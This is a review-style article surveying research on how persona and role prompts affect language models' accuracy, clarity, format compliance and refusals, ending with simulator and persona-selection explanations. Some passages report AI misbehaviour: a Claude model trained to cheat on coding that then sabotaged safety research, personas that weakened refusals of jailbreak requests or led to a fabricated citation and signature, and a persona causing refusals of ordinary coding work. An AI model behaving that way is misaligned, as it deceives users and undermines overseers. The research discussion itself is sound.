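*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, often without specifying the version. Some lacked a control without a persona. At least one used a stronger model to process the answers written with a persona, which made the comparison unequal. Most didn't separate persona details that should matter, such as expertise, from those that shouldn't, such as a name.

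The team then ran its own test on nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 27 tasks and 21,575 questions in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. They defined three measures of how personas ought to behave. The first, expertise advantage, is the accuracy with an expert persona $p$ on a task $T$ minus the accuracy with no persona:

$$\text{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$$

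It should be zero or positive, because an expert shouldn't do worse than the default. Robustness applies the same subtraction to a set $I$ of irrelevant personas and keeps the worst result:

$$\text{Rob}(I, T) = \min_{p \in I} \text{Adv}(p, T)$$

This should be zero. The irrelevant personas were 12 names ("Your name is Gustavo") and six favourite colours. Fidelity measures whether accuracy follows the order that the personas imply, for instance from an uneducated person up to a graduate. The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of persona pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If 12 are in the right order and 3 are in the wrong order, fidelity is $(12 - 3)/15 = 0.6$.

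Expert personas passed on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. A pass meant that the persona either improved accuracy or made no significant difference, and no significant difference was the most common result. Fixed personas such as "You are an expert in math" had a small positive effect on average, but it wasn't significant.

Significant average gains came only from personas that another model wrote for each question after reading it. These could be as narrow as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which rounds a number up to a whole number. Such a persona also gives the model a hint about which mathematics the question involves, and the gain may have come from that hint. The study did not test the hint without the role.

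The irrelevant details did more damage. Names or colours significantly affected accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, mostly for the worse. The robustness measure exaggerates the typical harm, because the worst of 12 names will look bad partly by luck. But luck can't explain the largest drop, which was almost 30 points, and a separate analysis that averaged over the personas also found significant losses.

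It is less clear that the name itself made the answers worse, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test an irrelevant sentence unconnected with identity, such as a remark about the weather. Any extra sentence might have had the same effect. Telling models not to let irrelevant attributes affect their answers improved robustness only in the two largest models, which have at least 70 billion parameters, and reduced the performance of smaller ones.

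Fidelity was weak for expertise. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points with each step from an unrelated expert to a related one to one matching the question's subject, and by 0.7 points with each step up in education. The largest Llama and Gemma models often did better with more educated roles, but in most tasks matching and unrelated experts did about equally well.

### World-class experts did no better than a "very intelligent assistant"

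Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested only open models. In December 2025, Basil and colleagues, the Wharton group, tested six commercial ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and ran each question 25 times with each prompt. The expert roles were "world-class" experts in fields from physics to history. Three other roles implied little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

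No role reliably improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The only significant gain, 9.8 points, came from the young child role on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one such result isn't very surprising among dozens of comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles gave no significant improvement for five of the six models, and the team counted nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained modestly from all five expert roles. For example, the engineering expert role raised its accuracy by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). This looks like a real effect on that model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no similar gain.

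Low-knowledge roles reduced accuracy more consistently. On GPQA Diamond, all three reduced o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role also reduced GPT-4o's. Expert roles could also lower scores if they didn't fit the question. When assigned the role of an expert in another field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in 10.6 of 25 attempts on average, usually saying it lacked the expertise. Such refusals lower the score but are little evidence of what the model knows. Matching the expert to the question avoided the refusals but didn't improve accuracy over the baseline.

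The comparison has a flaw, though, because the baseline already contained a flattering role. The system prompt read "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly", which Basil and colleagues describe as the default for GPQA. The experiment measured the effect of adding a world-class expert role to that prompt, so it can't show what either role would add to a question with no role. If the system prompt had already produced all the improvement a role can produce, the expert roles would have looked useless even though roles worked.

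The earlier tests make that less likely. Zheng and colleagues, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues, used controls with no persona and still found little benefit from naming an expert. But they tested different models, so the possibility remains open for these six. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with both an empty prompt and 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Using that design on these six models would settle the question. The paraphrases show how much results vary with the wording of one mild role, and comparing them with the empty prompt shows the effect of the role itself.

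The second half of the system prompt may also matter. A model told to follow instructions directly might play a toddler, or an economist faced with a physics question, more literally than it otherwise would, which could have inflated the losses.

The flawed baseline is still relevant for many practical purposes, because chat products commonly have a system prompt that describes an assistant, and their users want to know whether adding an expert persona helps. On the questions in this experiment, it mostly didn't. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that personas matter "less today" than people assumed when language models first came out. The experiment didn't include any early models, so it doesn't show whether the effect has shrunk.

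### A study with large gains picked its roles on the test questions

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues reported much better results for roles in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (October 2026). They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks with about 10,300 questions, running each prompt once. Five models came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lines, and the other 15 were open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Role prompts beat both controls in about two-thirds of the model-benchmark pairs, by up to 44 points.

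The prompt told the model that it was an expert, such as a mathematician, and asked it to use that expertise "to think step-by-step before answering". One control was the bare question, and the other added "Let's think step by step". The role prompt adds both a role and a request for steps to the bare question, and it differs from the second control in both the role and the wording of the request. Separating the effects of the role and the request would take four prompts: the question alone, with the role, with the request, and with both, keeping the wording of the request the same.

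Khan and colleagues tested the role alone only in a side experiment with six models and three benchmarks. Models scored higher with the role than with the bare question in 11 of 18 comparisons, lower in 6 and the same in one. All six models gained accuracy on TriviaQA, by an average of 2 points, but four lost accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The researchers had chosen each model's role and its position in the prompt based on scores on the same questions, so that choice alone could explain an average gain of 2 points.

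The main results have the same problem. For each model and benchmark, they show only the role and position that scored best on the test questions. For three of OpenAI's smaller models, the researchers also published the scores of all 24 combinations of eight roles and three positions. Averaging those scores for AQuA, the algebra set, gives a different picture:

| Model | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | Mathematician, average | All 24 role prompts, average | Best of 24 |
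|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1% | 85.0% | 79.9% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76.0% | 71.7% | 64.8% | 66.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 69.3% | 66.0% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

The best role prompt beat both controls for every model. The average role prompt did worse than the bare question for two of the three models, and for GPT-4.1-nano, only one of the 24 role prompts beat it. GPT-4o-mini gained from most of the roles, so they may have helped it on this set, although the prompt's request for steps may also have contributed.

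Khan and colleagues conclude that roles should match the task and that a mathematician role suits arithmetic. In these results, however, all three models scored lower on average with the mathematician role than with the question alone. The best role for algebra was a literacy specialist for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and a physician for GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1-nano scored 78.0% when the physician role came before the question and 52.4% when it came after, a difference that is hard to explain by expertise.

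The largest gain, 44 points for Google's Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, probably has little to do with reasoning. The model scored 20.9% with the question alone and 23.2% when asked for steps, about what it would get by guessing among five options. Yet on competition algebra from another benchmark, where the prompts specified an answer format, the same model got 86.1% right without a role.

The scoring program looked for the first text that looked like an answer, so it may have misread most of the baseline answers. A role prompt that led to tidier answers would then appear to improve the model's algebra. In the same study, the open model Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% when given the unsuitable role of a poet. That is far below what guessing would score, which also suggests that the program often found no usable answer.

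### Few tests cover reasoning models

Khan and colleagues argue that roles are still useful as a cheap alternative to reasoning models. But they tested no reasoning models and list the effect of roles on them as unexplored, so their work doesn't show that a role improves a model that already reasons at length.

The most direct evidence comes from Basil and colleagues, who tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini. Expert roles did not reliably improve either one. This is what one would expect if the early gains came from prompting a model to write out its steps, because reasoning models do that anyway. But o4-mini did worse with all three low-knowledge roles, so roles can still affect a model trained to reason.

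*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 roles on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The researchers divided each model's accuracy with its worst role by its accuracy with its best, so a ratio of 1 means that the role makes no difference. The ratio was 0.97 for Qwen3-32B, which had reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B, which did not. They link the difference to that training.

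In their own controlled test, the training had a much smaller effect. Training Llama 3.1 8B with this kind of reinforcement learning raised the ratio from 0.62 to 0.68. Size seems to matter as well, since Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.93 without this training. The ratio also tends to rise with accuracy. A 10-point gap between the worst and best role gives a ratio of 0.8 if the best score is 50%, but 0.89 if it is 90%.

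The ratio compares roles with each other, not with the bare question, so a low ratio doesn't show that a good role helps, either. The 16 roles included a "dumb" one, with which Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.9%, about 9 points less than as a math expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) did find gains over a prompt with no role for two models trained on a reasoning model's output, but the gains were in quality ratings on open-ended tasks.

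### Expertise in the prompt adds little to accuracy

When a model already works through a problem by default, adding a sentence that gives it an expert role has usually changed average accuracy by between a small loss and a gain of about 2 points. Exceptions include Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro and perhaps GPT-4o-mini on algebra. Nobody has shown how to predict these exceptions, and a gain on one model has not reliably meant a gain on another. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) likewise describes the effects in earlier tests as small, uneven across questions and hard to predict.

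Role instructions did produce large gains on letter and coin puzzles, but so did asking the model to write out its steps. The results for individual roles also count against the idea that naming an expert gives the model access to extra knowledge. The police officer role did about as well as the mathematician role, and the literacy specialist role did better than the mathematician role. In the two largest tests, matching the expert to the subject raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

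Roles that imply ignorance, by contrast, reduced accuracy in GPT-3.5 in 2023 and in o4-mini in 2025, on quite different questions. So the competence that a role implies does affect a model's answers, but mostly by making them worse. A model can respond to a toddler role by giving worse answers than it is able to, but a physicist role can't supply physics that the model never learned.

Almost all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which already specify what a good answer is. A request to review a lease leaves much more open, and a role could improve the response by filling in those details. A test that only counts correct options would miss any such improvement.

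## Why do studies of role instructions reach different results?

Studies of role instructions disagree mainly because they measure different things on different models. A role can make the same answer deeper and longer but also less clear and more likely to break a formatting rule. Researchers who score depth will report a benefit, those who score clarity will report harm, and those who average the two may find almost no effect.

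### Accuracy fell while some ratings rose

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason measured several outcomes on the same six open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, the larger Mixtral 8x7B, and two small models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

The study used 12 personas: eight experts, such as a mathematician or a professional writer, plus a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant one. Each persona had versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest maths persona was "You are a mathematician." The longest also included instructions to double-check every arithmetic operation and watch for sign errors.

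The results pointed in different directions:

- On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest.
- On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks in eight categories, a larger model rated the answers from 1 to 10. Ratings rose in writing, role-play, reasoning, STEM and extraction (pulling facts out of a text), and fell in maths, coding and the humanities.
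- On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, the safety monitor persona raised the share of harmful requests refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

A team that ran only MMLU would have concluded that roles do harm, and a team that ran only JailbreakBench would have recommended them.

Hu and colleagues explain the split by when a model learns each ability. It learns facts and basic reasoning in pretraining, the text-prediction stage, and tone, format and refusal in instruction tuning. A role resembles the instructions the model learned to follow in instruction tuning, so it should strengthen those behaviours. The researchers suggest that a role also puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. This would explain why the longest personas reduced accuracy the most and increased ratings and refusals the most.

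### The explanation fits only part of the evidence

The main weakness of this account is that Hu and colleagues sorted the tasks after seeing the results. They list reasoning among the abilities that come from pretraining, which a role should damage, but the reasoning score rose by 0.40. They attribute that gain to better-structured answers, but maths and coding answers need structure too, and those scores fell. The STEM score rose by 0.60 while the humanities score fell by 0.20, although both categories draw on established knowledge. Almost any pattern of gains and losses would fit the account if tasks can be sorted after the scores are known. A better test would have people sort new tasks into the two groups before running a model on them.

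The scores are also noisy, because each category has only ten tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, which the headline numbers appear to describe, the reasoning score rose from 7.30 to 7.70, but each score has an error margin of nearly half a point. The Llama 3.1 8B results offer some support, since its scores moved in the same direction as Qwen's in seven of the eight categories. But Mistral 7B got worse in all eight, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16. If roles reliably help with style and format, Mistral should have improved at writing or role-play.

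The way the team scored MMLU is another problem for the claim about recall. A program took the most probable answer letter instead of having the model write an answer. Most of Sclar and colleagues' layout tests were scored the same way, and a persona could change which letter is most probable, just as a layout can. Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A strong bias toward one letter could push a score below chance, but worse recall normally would not.

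For questions on social science and miscellaneous subjects, Hu and colleagues used a persona that described a helpful assistant rather than an expert. In their main results, Qwen lost about 5 points in those two areas and showed no change in STEM or the humanities, where the personas were experts. Elsewhere, though, the paper reports losses in all four areas. For Llama, just removing the default system prompt lowered the score by 4.4 points, so part of its loss with a persona may have come from replacing that prompt.

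One of their examples doesn't look like a failure of recall either. Without a persona, Mistral correctly calculated the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. With a mathematician persona, it began adding 3 and 6 to count the outcomes below 3, although there is only one.

These objections don't undermine the more modest claim that roles tend to improve how a model presents an answer more than whether the answer is correct. The earlier accuracy tests also support this claim. The evidence that roles damage stored knowledge is much weaker.

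### Depth rose and clarity fell

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested open-ended questions on a larger scale. They wrote 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question without a role, with a one-line expert role, and with a detailed role description. They chose the detailed role in two ways, and the better one had a second model pick it from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers on six criteria without knowing which prompt had produced them. These are some of its ratings out of five:

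| | No role | One-line expert | Detailed role, picked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Overall average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The overall average barely changed because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity cancelled out. Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology, so some loss of clarity was to be expected. But the one-line role also reduced clarity, by about half as much.

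The effect also depended on the type of question. On 850 questions that asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, the detailed role raised the average from 4.376 to 4.403. On 284 questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, it lowered the average from 4.435 to 4.319. Xiao and colleagues think an expert's caution and structured recommendations help people who need advice, while explanations are better in plain words.

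This means that the mix of questions in a benchmark can decide whether a role appears to help. If a fraction $q$ of the questions ask for explanations and the rest ask for advice, the expected change in the average is

$$0.027\,(1-q) - 0.116\,q.$$

In this study $q$ was about 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.009. The change becomes positive when $q$ falls below about 0.19. The role would therefore have raised the average score on a benchmark with 10% explanations and lowered it on one with 50%, even if the model behaved the same way on both. Both effects would be tiny on a five-point scale.

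Results also varied by subject, with the detailed role doing better in medicine and psychology and no role doing better in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest that medical and psychological questions are more often requests for advice. These patterns conflict when a tenant asks whether to sign a lease, because requests for advice favoured a role in this study but legal questions favoured no role.

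### Some of the extra depth is extra length

Answers written with the detailed roles were also much longer, and a judge may mistake length for depth. Xiao and colleagues did not adjust for length, but Ji, Lee and colleagues did in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took requests from real chat logs in which users had given the model a role, and made a copy of each request without the role. Eight models answered both versions, and a judge model scored the answers against a checklist written for each task.

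For the four Qwen3.5 models in the test, a role raised depth by 0.97 points on a five-point scale. The gain was 0.46 points when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, and 0.36 points in a regression that adjusted for length. So more than half of the extra depth, but not all of it, came with extra length.

Whether to subtract the effect of length depends on what one wants to know. The role made the answers longer, so a user who adds a role gets the whole gain of 0.97, but also has more to read. Finding out whether the role does anything that "write a longer, more technical answer" would not do requires testing that instruction on its own, which neither team did.

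### Model judges have preferences of their own

Most studies of open-ended answers use a language model as the judge, because human ratings are slow and expensive. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the biases of five such models. Some of the tests used pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with headings, bold type or lists. The bias score was

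$$b = P(\text{formatted answer preferred}) - P(\text{plain answer preferred}),$$

which is 0 for a neutral judge and 1 for a judge that always picks the formatted answer. Four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while the four biased judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. If a role leads a model to use more headings and lists, most of these judges would rate its answers higher even if the content were no better.

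Preferences about length varied more. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred an expanded answer to a short version about a third as long. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short one. Soumik tested neither of the judges that Hu's and Xiao's teams used, so we don't know whether length raised or lowered the scores those judges gave.

Hu and colleagues found that a model's ratings of its own answers can be misleading. When Mistral 7B rated its own answers to 100 maths questions, it scored the answer written with the maths persona higher on 68 of them. But on the maths tasks in MT-Bench, the outside judge gave Mistral 6.10 with that persona and 9.05 without it. The researchers concluded that Mistral was giving higher scores to longer, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong.

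Changing the judge can even reverse a result. Ji and colleagues had four models score the same 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen3.5 model. These are the changes they attributed to the role, in points on the five-point scale:

| Judge | Depth | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.35 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

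Two teams could therefore evaluate the same answers and disagree about whether roles improve correctness. The evidence that roles add depth is stronger, because all four judges found at least a small gain. Three human annotators also scored 100 pairs of answers without knowing which were written with a role instruction, and their depth scores agreed closely with the main judge's.

Ji and colleagues used one measure that needed no judge. To each request, they added one to three rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Adding a role lowered the share of answers that obeyed every rule in all eight models, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Length explained almost none of the drop.

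In one case, the user asked for a search pattern that would find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text and told the model not to use commas. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. When told to answer as an analyst, it began with "As an analyst," and the comma broke the rule. It then added a note saying that the pattern contained no commas, and the note itself contained one.

### The effect on refusals depends on the role

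The safety monitor's 17.7-point gain on JailbreakBench amounts to only 14 more refusals on a test of 79 prompts. In the main results for the same model, the gains on two larger sets of harmful requests were 4.8 and 2.4 points. The persona's text also told the model to keep firm boundaries against harmful content, so at least part of the gain may come from following that instruction. Hu and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so a prompt that made the model refuse everything would have got a perfect score.

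Fictional characters had a different effect. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models personas such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The test questions mixed harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python script. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona refused fewer of the harmful requests and more of the harmless ones than models without one. Over more than 100 exchanges, the persona faded and refusals of harmful requests returned towards their usual level. So the result also depends on how far into a conversation researchers measure it.

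Models with demographic personas once refused harmless requests much more often. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 open models personas defined by race, gender, religion or disability and asked them to classify texts. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time with a persona and about 75% without one, so the persona caused only a small part of the problem. Llama 3.2 3B, a later model, almost never refused. But another newer model, Gemma 2 9B, refused 13% of these requests with a persona and almost none without. The team concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas, and that the choice of model and task mattered more.

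A role can also remove a useful refusal. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a detailed medical case study with references to images, and the model refused because the images did not exist. When given the role of a medical researcher, it wrote the case study and later added an unsupported journal reference and the signature of a named doctor. Its depth score rose from 1 to 5.

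### The same role can affect two models differently

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same 12 programming tasks and the same personas, running each combination five times. One persona was a research librarian, described in several paragraphs that didn't mention code. As the librarian, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 67% of the tests, compared with 92% without a persona. In 55 of its 60 answers it pointed out that it was a librarian or made a similar disclaimer, and 12 contained no code. GPT-5.5 wrote the code without any such remark and passed 95% of the tests as the librarian, compared with 97% without a persona.

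Two engineer personas mostly changed the length of the answers. A minimalist engineer, whose description mentioned that he writes short code, cut Claude's output by 30%, and a thorough one increased it by 16%. Neither improved correctness, but both models already passed nearly all the tests. Salomon and colleagues had intended the librarian as a control and counted the disclaimers only after noticing them. With just 12 tasks, the difference in correctness between the two models was not significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for variation between tasks. The refusals are harder to dismiss because they appeared only in Claude's answers.

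Hu and colleagues argue that roles have more effect on models trained harder to follow system prompts. They ranked Mistral lowest on this and Llama highest. With the matching persona, MMLU scores fell by 1.4 points for Mistral, 2.7 for Qwen and 22.1 for Llama. With the safety persona, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 1.9, 7.0 and 9.1 points respectively. The order fits their argument, but three models that differ in many other ways can't establish the cause. Mistral already refused 85.5% of the harmful requests, so it had less room to improve. It also had by far the largest drop on MT-Bench, where a model less sensitive to roles should have changed least.

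In the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which persona was used hardly mattered. All 12 tended to raise the scores for reasoning, coding and STEM, the subjects that dominated the training data. Both models averaged 6.73 on MT-Bench with expert personas matched to the task, and they averaged 6.75 and 6.73 with randomly chosen personas. Hu and colleagues infer that the extra text prompted more reasoning and that the expertise was irrelevant. Other effects offset much of the gain, since the models averaged 6.51 and 6.78 with no persona, so only the first improved overall, and only a little. With the matching personas, the second model's MMLU accuracy also fell from 52.6% to 34.4%.

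Newer and much larger models also differ in how they respond to a role. In Ji and colleagues' test, a role raised the depth score by 0.53 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.39 for GPT-5.4, but left it unchanged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether a role is worth using can therefore depend on the model, even for the same request.

### When a role helps, does nothing or does harm

The table brings these results together with those of the accuracy tests. Several rows rest on a single study or a single model.

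| Situation | Usual effect of a role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended work that calls for specialist depth | Helps in most models, partly by making answers longer | Ji and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues |
| Medical or psychological questions | Helps slightly | Xiao and colleagues, one model |
| Harmful requests, with a role that tells the model to be careful | Helps; effect on harmless requests unknown | Hu and colleagues, small models |
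| Exam questions, with an expert role | Little or no reliable gain | Basil and colleagues and most other accuracy tests |
| Programming tasks the model can already do, with an engineer role | Changes length; no gain in correctness | Salomon and colleagues, two models |
| Plain explanations of a concept | Harms, mainly by reducing clarity | Xiao and colleagues, one model |
| Strict rules about format or wording | Harms | Ji and colleagues, all eight models |
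| A role that implies ignorance or an unrelated job | Often harms, depending on the model | Basil and colleagues; Salomon and colleagues |
| A fictional character, early in a conversation | Harms: fewer refusals of harmful requests, more of harmless ones | *Persistent Personas?*, seven models |

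## Why would naming a role change what a model writes?

The usual explanation is that a role provides evidence about who is writing. A base model learns from text by millions of people who knew different things and wrote in different ways. To predict the next word well, it has to infer from the words so far what sort of person probably wrote them. "You are an experienced housing lawyer" changes which writers are likely, and the predicted text changes to match. This requires no conscious thought, only that the model's probabilities shift roughly as they would after such an inference.

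The explanation accounts well for one odd pattern in the accuracy tests, where expert roles barely improved accuracy but ignorant roles noticeably reduced it. It fits some other results less well, and its early versions were mostly about base models, which few people use today.

### The same words could have many authors

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, pointed out that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue a prompt, not just how one particular person would. Suppose the prompt is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The next line could be the translation, but it could also be another French sentence from the same passage, which was GPT-3's most common mistake. Reynolds and McDonell advised writing prompts that fit the wanted continuation but not the unwanted ones.

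Naming a familiar character can change what a model writes by implying how that character should behave. Someone who wants thorough, simple explanations and honest corrections could list those wishes, but GPT-3 might respond with a comic dialogue in which it keeps telling the user that they are wrong. Reynolds and McDonell thought setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student was more reliable, because most text about teachers already implies the right behaviour. They offered this as practical advice and did not test it.

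To make the inference easy to follow, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements by a single author, with no byline.

Suppose an article opens with four statements from set A, and that the two sets are large, equal in size and don't overlap. A B-type author can't have written it. An A-type author would always open this way, but an O-type author would do so only about $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$ of the time. The opening therefore favours an A-type author over an O-type one by 16 to 1, and a good predictor should put the probability of another A statement at about 97%.

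Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles it then wrote, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and the rest fitted only an O-type author. The training data contained no mention of authors, but Andreas could use the numbers inside the network to identify an article's author type with 98% accuracy.

A larger model did something similar with a human character. Andreas gave an InstructGPT model a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, then added that this is incorrect. So the model could produce the right answer in both cases, and it wrote the mistake only for a character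 likely to make it. A role that implies ignorance could likewise lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly.

Andreas also discusses a test made up of questions whose most common answers on the web are wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to less than 20%. But the professor prompt also described a wish to answer truthfully and included examples of truthful answers, so the title "Professor" may have contributed very little.

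### How much should a role matter?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of inference mathematically, though for worked examples rather than roles. Its example prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". The lines share a hidden pattern, a name followed by a nationality, which the researchers call a concept. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt.

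They proved that the weight on wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, provided the concepts are different enough. If each example favours the right concept by 2 to 1, four examples together favour it by 16 to 1, and ten by 1,024 to 1. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that a simple statistical process generated the documents, which is not true of the web. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several later papers that relax these assumptions.

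With personas in place of concepts, the same average describes a role instruction:

$$p(y \mid x, r) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, r)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $r$ is the role instruction, $y$ is the answer and $z$ is a persona. The first factor is the probability of each persona given the prompt, and the second is the probability that that persona would answer $y$.

Suppose there are only two personas, an expert who answers 80% of questions correctly and a layperson who answers 40% correctly. Without a role, the model gives the expert a probability of 0.2. Its accuracy is then

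$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.48.$$

Now add "You are an expert". Suppose this sentence is 16 times as likely to appear before text by an expert as before text by a layperson, which makes it as informative as the four opening statements in the encyclopedia. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 16. The odds on the expert were 1 to 4 and become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, so accuracy rises to

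$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72.$$

These invented numbers show how one sentence with no information about the task could add 24 points. The model already had the expert's knowledge, but without that sentence it mostly wrote as someone other than the expert would.

### From many authors to one assistant

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) presents one of the best-known versions of this idea. It draws on a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which distinguishes a simulator from the characters it simulates. On this view, the model is the simulator and has no beliefs or goals of its own, though its characters can appear to have both.

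Shanahan and colleagues also argued that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They compared this to the game of 20 questions, in which one player tries to guess an object the other has in mind. A person picks an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. A role instruction likewise leaves many characters possible, and each sentence of the answer narrows them down. If the first sentence contains a blunder, the model becomes more likely to write the rest of the answer as a layperson would.

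Their focus was the base model. In February 2026 Marks, Lindsey and Olah extended the picture to trained assistants in what they call the persona selection model. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of their work, post-training refines one character, the Assistant, without fundamentally changing its nature. The full post by Anthropic sets out the steps in more detail:

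1. Pretraining teaches the model to simulate many personas, and so gives it many hypotheses about what an AI assistant might be like.
2. Each post-training example acts as evidence. If training rewards a certain response, personas that would have given that response become more probable.
3. The result is a narrower distribution over assistant personas, which the prompt can narrow or shift further.

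Anthropic's best evidence comes from unexpected side effects of training. When its researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. According to the persona selection model, this happened because the training made Claude act more like the sort of people who cheat, some of whom are malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, because cheating on request is much weaker evidence of a bad character.

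*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for the idea that pretraining and post-training do different things. A base model whose pretraining included added data about a desired persona scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, and an ordinary base model scored 49.3%, which was not a significant difference. Most of the gap between them appeared only after post-training.

If post-training makes a knowledgeable assistant the default, an expert role has much less left to do. Suppose it raises the prior probability of the expert in the toy model from 0.2 to 0.95. These are the accuracies before and after that change, with a layperson role that is exactly as informative as the expert role but points the other way:

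| Prior probability of the expert | No role | Expert role | Layperson role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 72% | 41% |
| 0.95 | 78% | 80% | 62% |

The expert role now raises accuracy by only 2 points, because the most accurate persona in the model is right 80% of the time. The layperson role lowers accuracy by 16 points. When the prior was 0.2, the expert role had by far the larger effect.
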